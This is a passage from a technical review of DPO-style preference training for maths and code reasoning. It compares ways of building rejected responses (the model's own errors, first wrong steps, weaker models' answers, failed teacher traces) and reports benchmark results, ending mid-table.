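Some chosen responses reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, put the rate at about 8% for answers picked by majority vote. The rate was higher for problems that the model rarely solved. Among solutions whose right answer appeared only once in 256 attempts, 16% used a wrong method and another 16% contained a smaller mistake. A large K therefore keeps more hard problems in the training data, but the chosen responses it adds tend to be the least reliable.

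The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options will produce at least one right and one wrong answer in eight attempts 90% of the time, so even a question it knows nothing about will usually produce a preference pair. Pang and colleagues recognised this problem with ARC, but accuracy still rose.

The check can put correct solutions on the rejected side because it fails to extract the answer. For example, Tu and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7 on four maths benchmarks and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.9. After fine-tuning on solutions in the expected format, Llama scored 25.5. Many of its earlier failures must have been due to format, and preference pairs sampled before fine-tuning would mostly have taught it where to write the answer.

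A judge allows more variation in formatting and phrasing than exact matching does, but it also makes mistakes. When Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 200 short answers, it accepted none of the wrong ones but rejected 16 of the 120 right ones.

Such errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose the check wrongly fails 1% of right solutions. About 1% of the samples marked wrong are then actually right when p is 0.5, rising to 16% when p is 0.95 and half when p is 0.99. When one of these samples is used as the rejected response, DPO contrasts two correct solutions, much as it contrasted two refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

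Truncated outputs cause a related problem. A solution that hits the length limit fails the check, even if the work up to that point is good. If many of the wrong samples are truncated, the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses is length, and the model can widen the margins by writing less. Pang and colleagues removed examples that were too long for the model's context.

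In the remaining case the label is correct but crude. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes a solution that is sound except for one logical inconsistency. An outcome check would just mark the whole solution as wrong. In a similar example from Hwang and colleagues, the model adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it, then continues sensibly from the wrong number.

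### Repeated rounds of DPO

Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 that pairs made this way could produce large gains. They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, now a very old model, and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They trained in four rounds, each using 55,000 to 60,000 pairs and the previous round's model as the reference. The loss was DPO plus a likelihood term divided by response length, with its weight α set to 1. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the four rounds.

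| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows gives an estimate of what the rejected responses contributed. Both methods train the model to imitate the right solutions, but only the one in the fourth row also uses the wrong ones. Their scores differ by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC, but by only 0.9 on MATH, where the model was very weak.

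In the third row, DPO without the likelihood term did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both maths benchmarks, so the pairs weren't enough by themselves. Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities on GSM8K and found likelihood displacement under plain DPO. Fine-tuning instead raised the probability of the wrong solutions almost as much as that of the right ones. The combined loss made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

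Sampling new pairs for a second round also helped more than adding pairs to the first. The second round reached 78.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.8% when the first round used twice as many pairs. But the gain per round fell from 17.5 points in the first to 0.5 in the fourth. One likely reason is that Pang and colleagues used the same problems throughout, so the model made fewer informative mistakes as training went on.

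The multi-round experiment by Tu and colleagues came a year later and used a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's final score was close to those of models trained by reinforcement learning. They ran six rounds on 8,000 problems from the upper three of MATH's five difficulty levels, pairing right and wrong samples and training on the pairs with the plain DPO loss. Scores had almost stopped rising after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last gave further gains. On four GPUs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, so most of the time was now spent generating responses.

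| Benchmark | Before | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 74.8 |
| Minerva Math | 15.4 | 35.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 36.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.2 |

About half of the rise in the average comes from 15 more solved problems on two small tests, AIME with 30 problems and AMC 2023, an easier contest, with 40 here. The gains on the three larger tests are more reliable, and they're still between 10 and 20 points.

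Tu and colleagues did not run the same six rounds with fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the wrong ones contributed. The experiment does show that plain DPO on randomly paired samples can work well without a likelihood term, at least for this model.

### Cutting the pair at the first wrong step

In 2024 several groups tried to stop DPO from penalising the correct steps in a wrong solution by limiting the comparison to the step where the solution goes wrong.

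To build their pairs in *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) prompted the model to number its steps and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person found the first incorrect step in each solution, which became the rejected response. The model then continued several times from the correct steps before that error. If a continuation reached the right answer and its first step passed a check for correctness, that step became the chosen response.

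For the shirt solution that ends in 34, the result would be:

- Prompt: the problem, followed by "25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30."
- Chosen: "30 × 1.1 = 33."
- Rejected: "Shops charge tax on the list price, so the tax is 4."

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, but with the correct opening moved into the prompt. Writing s for the opening:

```
margin = log( π(step⁺|x, s) / π_ref(step⁺|x, s) ) − log( π(step⁻|x, s) / π_ref(step⁻|x, s) )
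```

The update no longer touches the correct steps directly, and it leaves out everything after the mistake.

Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 such pairs. In a comparison with plain DPO, they used 5,000 examples for each method and tested on the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
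| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the advantage for the small model is weak evidence. The advantage for the large model is more convincing, and that model reached 64.7% with the full dataset.

*Step-DPO* compared corrections written by the model being trained with corrections written by GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% with its own corrections and 55.1% with GPT-4's, a difference no larger than the standard error. The rejected step was the model's own mistake in both cases, so the experiment didn't test who should write the rejected response. This makes it narrower evidence than the paper's reputation suggests for the claim that a model's own data beats GPT-4's. Lai and colleagues' explanation for the difference is still plausible. GPT-4's wording is much less likely under the model being trained, and DPO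 has trouble raising the probability of such text.

Instead of using GPT-4, Hwang and colleagues had the model write four continuations from every step of a wrong solution. They called the first step from which all four failed the "first pit" and used it as the rejected response. The chosen response was a whole successful continuation from the step before. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on several versions of these pairs.

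| Chosen response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Whole continuation | First pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| Whole continuation | First pit and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |
| First step of the continuation | First pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |

The second and third rows differ only in the rejected response, unlike the rows in the GPT-4 comparison. Leaving out the text after the mistake raised scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. This fits the idea that much of the text after a mistake is reasonable work on a wrong number, and that training shouldn't discourage such work.

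Four continuations are only a rough test of a step. If the model still has a 30% chance of success after a correct but difficult step, all four will fail 24% of the time, and DPO will then treat a good step as rejected. Hwang and colleagues accept that a pit may just be a step the model can't use. But testing more carefully, with 8, 16 or 32 continuations, left the scores of another model, Mistral-7B, flat or slightly lower.

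### Giving each step its own credit

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, explained why these methods might work by borrowing two quantities from reinforcement learning. The Q-value of a step is the chance of reaching the right answer by continuing from it. The advantage of a step is the change in this chance:

```
A(step i) = Q(step i) − Q(step i − 1)
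```

The following invented values for the shirt solution show how this separates the mistake from the rest.

| Step | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first step) | 0.70 | |
| 25% of 40 is 10. | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 40 − 10 = 30. | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Shops charge tax on the list price, so the tax is 4. | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| 30 + 4 = 34. | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The last step contains the wrong answer but gets almost no blame, because the solution was already lost. Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO on pairs of alternative next steps, drawn in a particular way according to their advantages, has the same optimum as this objective:

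```
maximise the sum over steps of   log π(step i | x, earlier steps) · exp( A(step i) / β )
```

With β at 0.1, the two correct steps in the example have a weight of 2.7, the invented rule 0.0002 and the final addition 0.6. The model learns to imitate each step roughly in proportion to how much it helps.

In practice they used a simpler version they call per-step DPO. For each problem they took eight wrong solutions, estimated the Q-value of every step from sampled continuations, and cut each solution off after its first pit. The estimate counts a step as recoverable if any of five continuations succeeds. A hard but correct step with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.83, while a disastrous one with a 2% chance scores only 0.10, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

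The experiments used DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B with 8,000 to 128,000 synthetic problems. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the problems and their solutions. Per-step DPO reached about the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to only doubling the number of problems.

This is the source of the paper's "eight-fold" claim, which sounds larger than the gain in accuracy. In the paper's measurements, the error rate under supervised fine-tuning falls with the number of problems D roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH. Eight times the data therefore cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The saving is in problems, not compute, because estimating the Q-values requires many extra continuations.

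When Setlur and colleagues ran plain DPO on pairs of whole right and wrong solutions, it did not improve on supervised fine-tuning on MATH, and it did worse as the number of problems grew. Adjusting β didn't fully prevent this. Pairing the solutions with the greatest edit distance between them helped somewhat but still fell short of per-step DPO. The reason may be that, in their measurements of Q-values, per-step DPO raised the chance of success at every step, while plain DPO raised it only at later steps, after the model had made the important decisions.

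Step-level rejected responses also repaired some of the damage from bad chosen responses. Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended in the right answer. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse, and per-step DPO then raised accuracy by more than six points. In a further version, they also rejected low-value steps inside correct solutions, which improved results on MATH again.

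### What later work changed

Later methods still focus on steps but find them differently. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several that grade steps with tree search, a judge or a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole solution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline and labels its steps automatically with a process reward model and eight sampled completions per step instead of GPT-4.

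Other papers criticise training on only one step. *CPL* (2024) argues that finding the first error and sampling a replacement may give accurate preferences but explores too few of the possible solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives every step a reward instead of training only on the first wrong one.

Later work has supported the theory more than the particular recipes. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar equivalence between per-step DPO and advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, and trains on the steps that matter most for success. Its version of DPO beat plain DPO on all seven scores in one comparison, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. The two largest gains, both from 20.00 to 26.67, each appear to represent two more solved problems out of 30.

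These methods also date from when models wrote short, numbered solutions. A current reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model may make a mistake, notice it and go back. A rule that rejects the first incorrect step would penalise an error that the model was about to fix. The Q-value handles this better because it stays high after a mistake that the model usually corrects, but estimating it along a very long trace would take a lot of compute.

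Since 2024, it has become less clear whether whole wrong solutions work well as rejected responses. Tu and colleagues found that they did for Qwen2.5, which seems to contradict Setlur and colleagues. Differences between the starting models may partly explain the disagreement. Each row below shows one round of plain DPO on whole right and wrong solutions.

| Study | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After |
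|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, chat version | GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base model | Average of four | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, base model | Average of four | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on the chosen responses | GSM8K | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on 299,000 solutions | MATH | 54.8 | 55.0 |
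| Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B, fine-tuned on its own right solutions | MATH | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Tu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on formatted solutions | Average of four | 25.4 | 25.7 |

The researchers had not fine-tuned the first three models on maths before DPO, and these models gained between 4.7 and 6.3 points. They had fine-tuned the other four, none of which gained more than 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on correct solutions may already give a model much of what it could learn from these pairs, such as the answer format and a preference for familiar methods.

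The pattern has exceptions. On ARC, Pang and colleagues' fine-tuned model still improved from 79.8% to 83.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter model in Lai and colleagues' comparison gained 0.8 points on MATH. The studies also used different model families and paired solutions differently. Tu and colleagues attribute Llama's poor result to the base model, which, unlike Qwen, doesn't tend to check and revise its work. Llama also solved only 48.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 87.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, so about half of similar training problems would have produced no pair for Llama.

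A toy experiment by Setlur and colleagues supports the idea that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less to learn from its own mistakes. They trained a model to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard decision is which arm to take from the centre. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started from an early checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, but did not reduce them when it started from a late checkpoint that had memorised the training answers.

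This limitation applies directly to reasoning models, which normally undergo extensive supervised fine-tuning before DPO. It gives developers a reason to look elsewhere for mistakes. They could use smaller models, whose errors were more useful for training than the student's own in Cai and colleagues' experiments, or a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions, as Di and colleagues propose.

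## Wrong answers from weaker models and failed teacher attempts

Developers can use a smaller model's mistakes instead of the model's own, which takes little compute. In the simplest version, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. Developers don't check the answers, because they assume the larger model's are usually better. PORT, a 2024 method better known for corrupting digits in correct solutions, also has a version that takes its rejected responses from a weaker model.

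### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on two responses that are both no better than its own, because it learns from the difference in quality between them, the delta. They hypothesised that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the student (the model being trained) can already produce, so fine-tuning on it does harm or at best doesn't help, but DPO on the pair takes the student beyond the quality of the chosen response.

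They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one instead raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged. DPO had trained the model to write more headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

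In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters). In the original recipe, large models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o graded the answers, which cost about $10,000 for the grading alone. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the large models and GPT-4o with two small models from the same family.

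| Preference data | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

For reasoning, the GSM8K column is better evidence than the MATH column. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's score, so the chosen responses on those problems weren't weak. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the 0.5B model scored 39.2. Both were well below the student's 76.0, yet training on pairs of their responses raised the student's score to 79.8.

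Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from one to five. The student's gains grew with the average gap in grade between chosen and rejected responses, up to a gap of about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses beyond the student's own level made little difference. The student got worse with two pairings, in which the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B and 14B models. In both cases, the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing behaviour better than the student's own.

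They proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a logistic-regression classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine between that vector and an ideal one. Preferring the better teacher's labels over the worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. The useful part of this movement is:

```
( cos_better − cos_worse ) · ( 1 − cos_student² )
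```

If the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.5, the expression is 0.15, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. For a student at 0.9 it falls to 0.04, so the same teachers help a better student less. The rest of the movement is noise from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, this noise is nearly always at right angles to the student's own errors, so at first it does little to amplify them. But it accumulates, so the student improves for a while and can then get worse.

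### Weak-model pairs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* applies this idea to long reasoning traces. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, both in thinking mode. The team filtered the chosen responses by topic and for signs of another model's identity. They did not filter the rejected ones, reasoning that an incorrect response might provide a useful contrast. For earlier models they had used a judge and a varied pool of models, but few models with openly readable reasoning traces were available for such a pool.

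The team compared DPO with further imitation of the same chosen responses, using a development version of the 7B model.

| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO with the 0.6B model's responses rejected | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

Imitation made the model worse on everything, while DPO improved its maths and code at some cost to instruction-following. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the student, so this isn't quite the situation that Geng and colleagues described. *Olmo 3* attributes the harm from imitation to the student having already trained on better traces than Qwen3 32B's. The comparison shows that the rejected responses were useful, but it doesn't test whether a 0.6B model was the best source of them.

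The benefit of DPO remained after reinforcement learning. In single runs on the 7B model, reinforcement learning alone raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. *Olmo 3* names Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as an earlier reasoning model with a preference stage, and cites it for pairing models of different ability. *Olmo 3* describes the useful contrast as a difference in reasoning quality, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) likewise looks for the signal in the reasoning more than in the final answer.

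### Learning to recognise the author

When the same two models write every pair, their habits can reveal which response is the chosen one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how reliably. Suppose a habit such as putting the answer in bold appears in a share p⁺ of the larger model's responses and p⁻ of the smaller model's. Someone who knows only whether each response has the habit can pick out the chosen one with this accuracy:

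```
accuracy = 1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2
```

If the shares are 90% and 30%, the guess is right 80% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the two models' responses still differ in the same ways. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only formatting distinguished the two sides of one pairing perfectly and those of another fairly well (an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance).

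Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B on a dataset built with many source models and a judge, and on versions in which two models had rewritten all the responses. The judged data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. On GSM8K, the gains were 6.3 points with the judged data and 0.5 with the two-model versions. During training, models distinguished chosen from rejected responses much more accurately in the two-model pairs than in the judged ones, as one would expect if they had found a shortcut. Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two helped three of the four students tested, but the results stayed well below those with judged data.

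This contradicts the main result of Geng and colleagues, whose two-model data matched judged data. The two groups used different student models and mostly different source models, and Curci and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. Neither group verified that the rejected responses were wrong, so some pairs probably contained two correct solutions that differed only in style.

### Smaller models compared with the student

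Cai and colleagues removed that uncertainty by checking every response. They trained Qwen2.5 students of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For the programming experiments, they first trained each student to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 problems. They then applied DPO on another 24,248 problems, using a new GPT-4o solution to each as the chosen response. Every chosen response passed the unit tests, and every rejected response failed at least one. For each student size, they varied only the source of the rejected responses.

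The rejected responses came from three kinds of source: the student after fine-tuning, which is the usual on-policy choice; the original student, before it had seen GPT-4o's solutions; and the original version of a smaller Qwen2.5 model. As a control, the researchers continued fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The table gives avg@4 on 5,000 held-out problems.

| Student | Before DPO | Chosen responses only | Student's errors, fine-tuned version | Student's errors, original version | Smaller models' errors |
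|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations of student and smaller model in the last column beat both versions of the student. The three smaller students did worse with their own errors as rejected responses than with no rejected responses. This fits the earlier pattern in which heavily fine-tuned models gained little from their own complete wrong solutions.

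The advantage is mostly in how reliably the students solve problems. With rejected responses from the 0.5B model, the 7B student solved 70.5% of the problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 69.9% with its own. Its accuracy per attempt differed much more, at 58.5% against 52.7%. When the 72B student always took the most probable next token instead of sampling, it scored 68.1% to 68.6% with rejected responses from smaller models, and 68.0% and 68.3% with its own errors. On four other programming benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations beat both versions of the student on the weighted average.

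The mathematics results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. For these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 generated the correct traces, about 33,500 for fine-tuning and 12,300 for DPO, and an answer checker confirmed that the rejected traces were wrong.

| Student, on MATH-500 | Before DPO | Chosen responses only | Student's errors, fine-tuned version | Student's errors, original version | Smaller Qwen models' errors |
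|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 78.5 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 79.6–80.2 |
| 14B | 81.5 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.0–83.2 |
| 32B | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.4–89.1 |
| 72B | 91.0 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.5–92.7 |

Of the 14 combinations with a smaller Qwen model, 11 beat both versions of the student on MATH-500, and 11 beat them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME combined. For the 72B student, errors from three of the four smaller models gave slightly lower MATH-500 scores than its own errors did. Each MATH-500 score has a standard error of more than a point, so the consistent direction is more informative than any single difference. The AIME scores are noisier. The 7B student scored 22.9% with errors from the 1.5B model and 11.7% with errors from the 3B model, a gap that the source alone does not easily explain.

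The smaller model doesn't have to come from the same family as the student. Training with Llama models' wrong answers as the rejected responses gave better results than using the students' own errors in all nine programming comparisons and in eight of nine on MATH-500. The 14B student got its best MATH-500 score, 84.6%, when the rejected responses came from Llama 3.2 3B.

Smaller models also need less compute, although the smallest doesn't always need the least. The researchers estimated from parameters and tokens that generating rejected responses with smaller models took between 1% and 50% of the compute needed with the student's original version. But the 0.5B model's rejected responses averaged 467 tokens, against 263 for the 1.5B model, and it needed 1.22 GPU-hours to write eight candidates for every problem, while the 1.5B model needed only 0.53.

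### A linear model of the DPO update

Cai and colleagues replaced the student with a simpler model to analyse why one source might work better than another. This model represents each response by a fixed list of features, φ, and training changes only a list of coefficients, v, which starts at zero.

```
π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( v · φ(x, y) )

margin = v · ( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) )
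```

Features that the two responses share cancel in the margin. The others push v towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Some of these pushes improve the student's answers and others don't. Let u be the direction in which a small change in v would raise the expected test score fastest. The value of a rejected response is then how much further it pushes the student along u than an average response from some baseline source would:

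```
k = u · ( average φ of the baseline responses − φ(x, y⁻) )

transfer mass  a = average of |k|
adverse share  c = ( average of |k|, counting only negative k and taking the rest as 0 ) / a
net transfer     = a · ( 1 − 2c )
```

Transfer mass is the total push along u, counting both directions. The adverse share is the fraction of this total that goes in the wrong direction, and net transfer is what remains after the opposing pushes cancel.

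Cai and colleagues illustrate the features with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program is `max(xs)`. One wrong program is `min(xs)`, and another is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. The first feature is 1 for taking the maximum and −1 for taking the minimum. The second is 1 if the program adds a lower limit of zero and 0 otherwise. This puts `max(xs)` at (1, 0), `min(xs)` at (−1, 0) and `max(0, max(xs))` at (1, 1). The baseline is a neutral text at (0, 0).

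If the student still confuses maximum and minimum, u is (1, 0), and k is +1 for the minimum and −1 for the near miss. A source that produces the minimum three quarters of the time and the near miss otherwise has a mass of 1, an adverse share of 0.25 and a net transfer of 0.5. A source with the opposite proportions has a net transfer of −0.5. But if the student reliably takes the maximum and tends to add the limit, u is (0, −1), and k is +1 for the near miss and 0 for the minimum. The second source then has the higher net transfer, 0.75 compared with 0.25. The model is therefore compatible with other studies' finding that near misses teach most.

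The researchers proved that a source's advantage over the baseline is at least K × net transfer − E. K grows in proportion to the total size of the training steps and E grows with the square of that total, so the guarantee only holds for a small amount of training. Nobody can directly observe the mass or the adverse share in a real language model. The theory doesn't predict that smaller models will do better, but it did suggest three experiments.

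Likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability during training, was a poor guide to which source of rejected responses was better. When the 14B student trained with errors from the 3B model, that log-probability fell by 10.2 on average. With the fine-tuned student's own errors, it fell by only 6.8, but accuracy was more than four points lower.

### Mixing the sources

In the linear model, the net transfer of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' net transfers, so if smaller models are better sources, accuracy should rise steadily as their share of the rejected responses grows. Cai and colleagues tested this on the 14B student, using errors from the student's original version as the remaining rejected responses.

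| Share from the smaller model | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 | 59.58 |
| 25% | 61.58 | 60.87 |
| 50% | 62.04 | 61.80 |
| 75% | 62.67 | 62.08 |
| 100% | 63.28 | 62.63 |

Accuracy rose at every step. With the Llama model, replacing the first quarter of the student's errors gave over half the total gain, so developers who already have a dataset of these errors could improve it without replacing them all.

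### Rejected responses attached to the wrong problem

The second experiment tested whether a rejected response has to answer the right question. Cai and colleagues moved the smaller models' wrong programs to other problems, renamed the main function to fit, and kept only programs that failed the new problem's tests. In another version, they shuffled the code tokens into a meaningless order. As a control, they used artificial gibberish of the same length.

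| Student | Chosen responses only | Gibberish | Shuffled tokens | Wrong problem | Right problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

When the rejected programs came from other problems, DPO kept more than half of its gain over fine-tuning alone at every student size, and all of it for the 7B student. Such pairs can't show the student a mistake in solving the given problem. In the shirt example, this would mean rejecting "The discount is 25. 40 − 25 = 15." as an answer to a question about train times. Most of what the students learned from DPO on these datasets must therefore have been more general, such as giving a lower probability to the kind of code that small models write.

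Restoring the right problem added 0.3 to 1.2 points for the three larger students, so learning from specific mistakes can account for at most that much here. Shuffled tokens beat gibberish at all four sizes, though only by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Making text less likely helps only if the text resembles something the student might write. Gibberish added almost nothing for the three larger students, even though DPO reduced its probability more than that of any real code.

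These results are in tension with those of Curci and colleagues, who treat the same kind of general, source-dependent signal as a harmful shortcut. This may be partly because some of a small model's habits, such as mishandling special cases, are not superficial and make programs fail on many different problems. The verified labels may also have helped. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the fine-tuned student was the worst source at all four sizes, even though it had learned to write like GPT-4o. If recognisable style were the main danger, it should have been the safest.

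### Choosing less likely responses

For the third experiment, each source wrote eight candidates per problem, and Cai and colleagues scored each one by its average log-probability per token under the 14B student's reference model. From the same candidates they built three datasets: one favoured less likely responses, one chose at random, and one favoured more likely responses. They kept a problem only if the three selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by no more than 32 tokens, so that the less likely responses weren't just worse or longer.

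| Source of the candidates | Less likely | Random | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| 14B, the student's original version | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

For every source, less likely responses worked better as rejected responses than more likely ones, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. A plausible reason is that a wrong program the student assigns high probability to shares many features with its correct ones, so there is less to contrast.

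Average log-probability doesn't explain the whole advantage of smaller models, though. The less likely responses from the student's original version averaged −0.36 per token, compared with −0.26 for the 3B model's more likely ones. By this measure, the original version's responses should have been the better rejected responses, but they led to accuracy almost three points lower. In the main experiment, errors from the 7B model and the original 14B model were about equally likely under the reference model, but the 7B model's errors led to accuracy two points higher.

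### Failed attempts by the teacher

A strong teacher also fails sometimes, and developers who train on its output normally discard the failed traces. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used them as rejected responses in a method called REDI (reinforcement distillation). The traces came from Open-R1, a public dataset for which DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem until it succeeded. A trace counted as correct only if both a judge and an automatic answer checker accepted it, so some "failures" were probably right answers that one of the two rejected. The resulting data contained 78,000 correct traces and 53,000 pairs of a correct and a failed trace.

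The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It first imitated the correct traces and then trained on the pairs for one epoch, a single pass over the data, with this loss:

```
loss = − log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|  +  α · log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|
```

Here |y| is the response's length in tokens, and α, set to 0.8, controls how strongly training pushes against the rejected response. The loss has no reference model or logistic function, so a pair keeps its full weight however far apart its responses have moved.

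Xu, Peng and colleagues arrived at this loss after finding that a lower β in DPO gave higher accuracy but made training less stable. At the best learning rate for each setting, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 82.3% with β at 0.001 and 81.2% with β at 0.01. This may be because the DPO gradient gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, and over traces of thousands of tokens the margin can easily reach 300. At that margin, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 with β at 0.01, but only to 0.43 with β at 0.001. However, with β at 0.001 and a learning rate five times higher, both responses became much less likely and accuracy collapsed.

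SimPO, a variant of DPO with a minimum margin and no reference model, showed the same trade-off, as did the new loss with α at 1. Reducing α to 0.8 let the student train at the higher learning rate without collapsing, because the push towards the correct trace always outweighed the push away from the failed one. Reducing α further, to 0.5 or 0.2, tended to lower peak accuracy.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five |
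|---|---|---|---|
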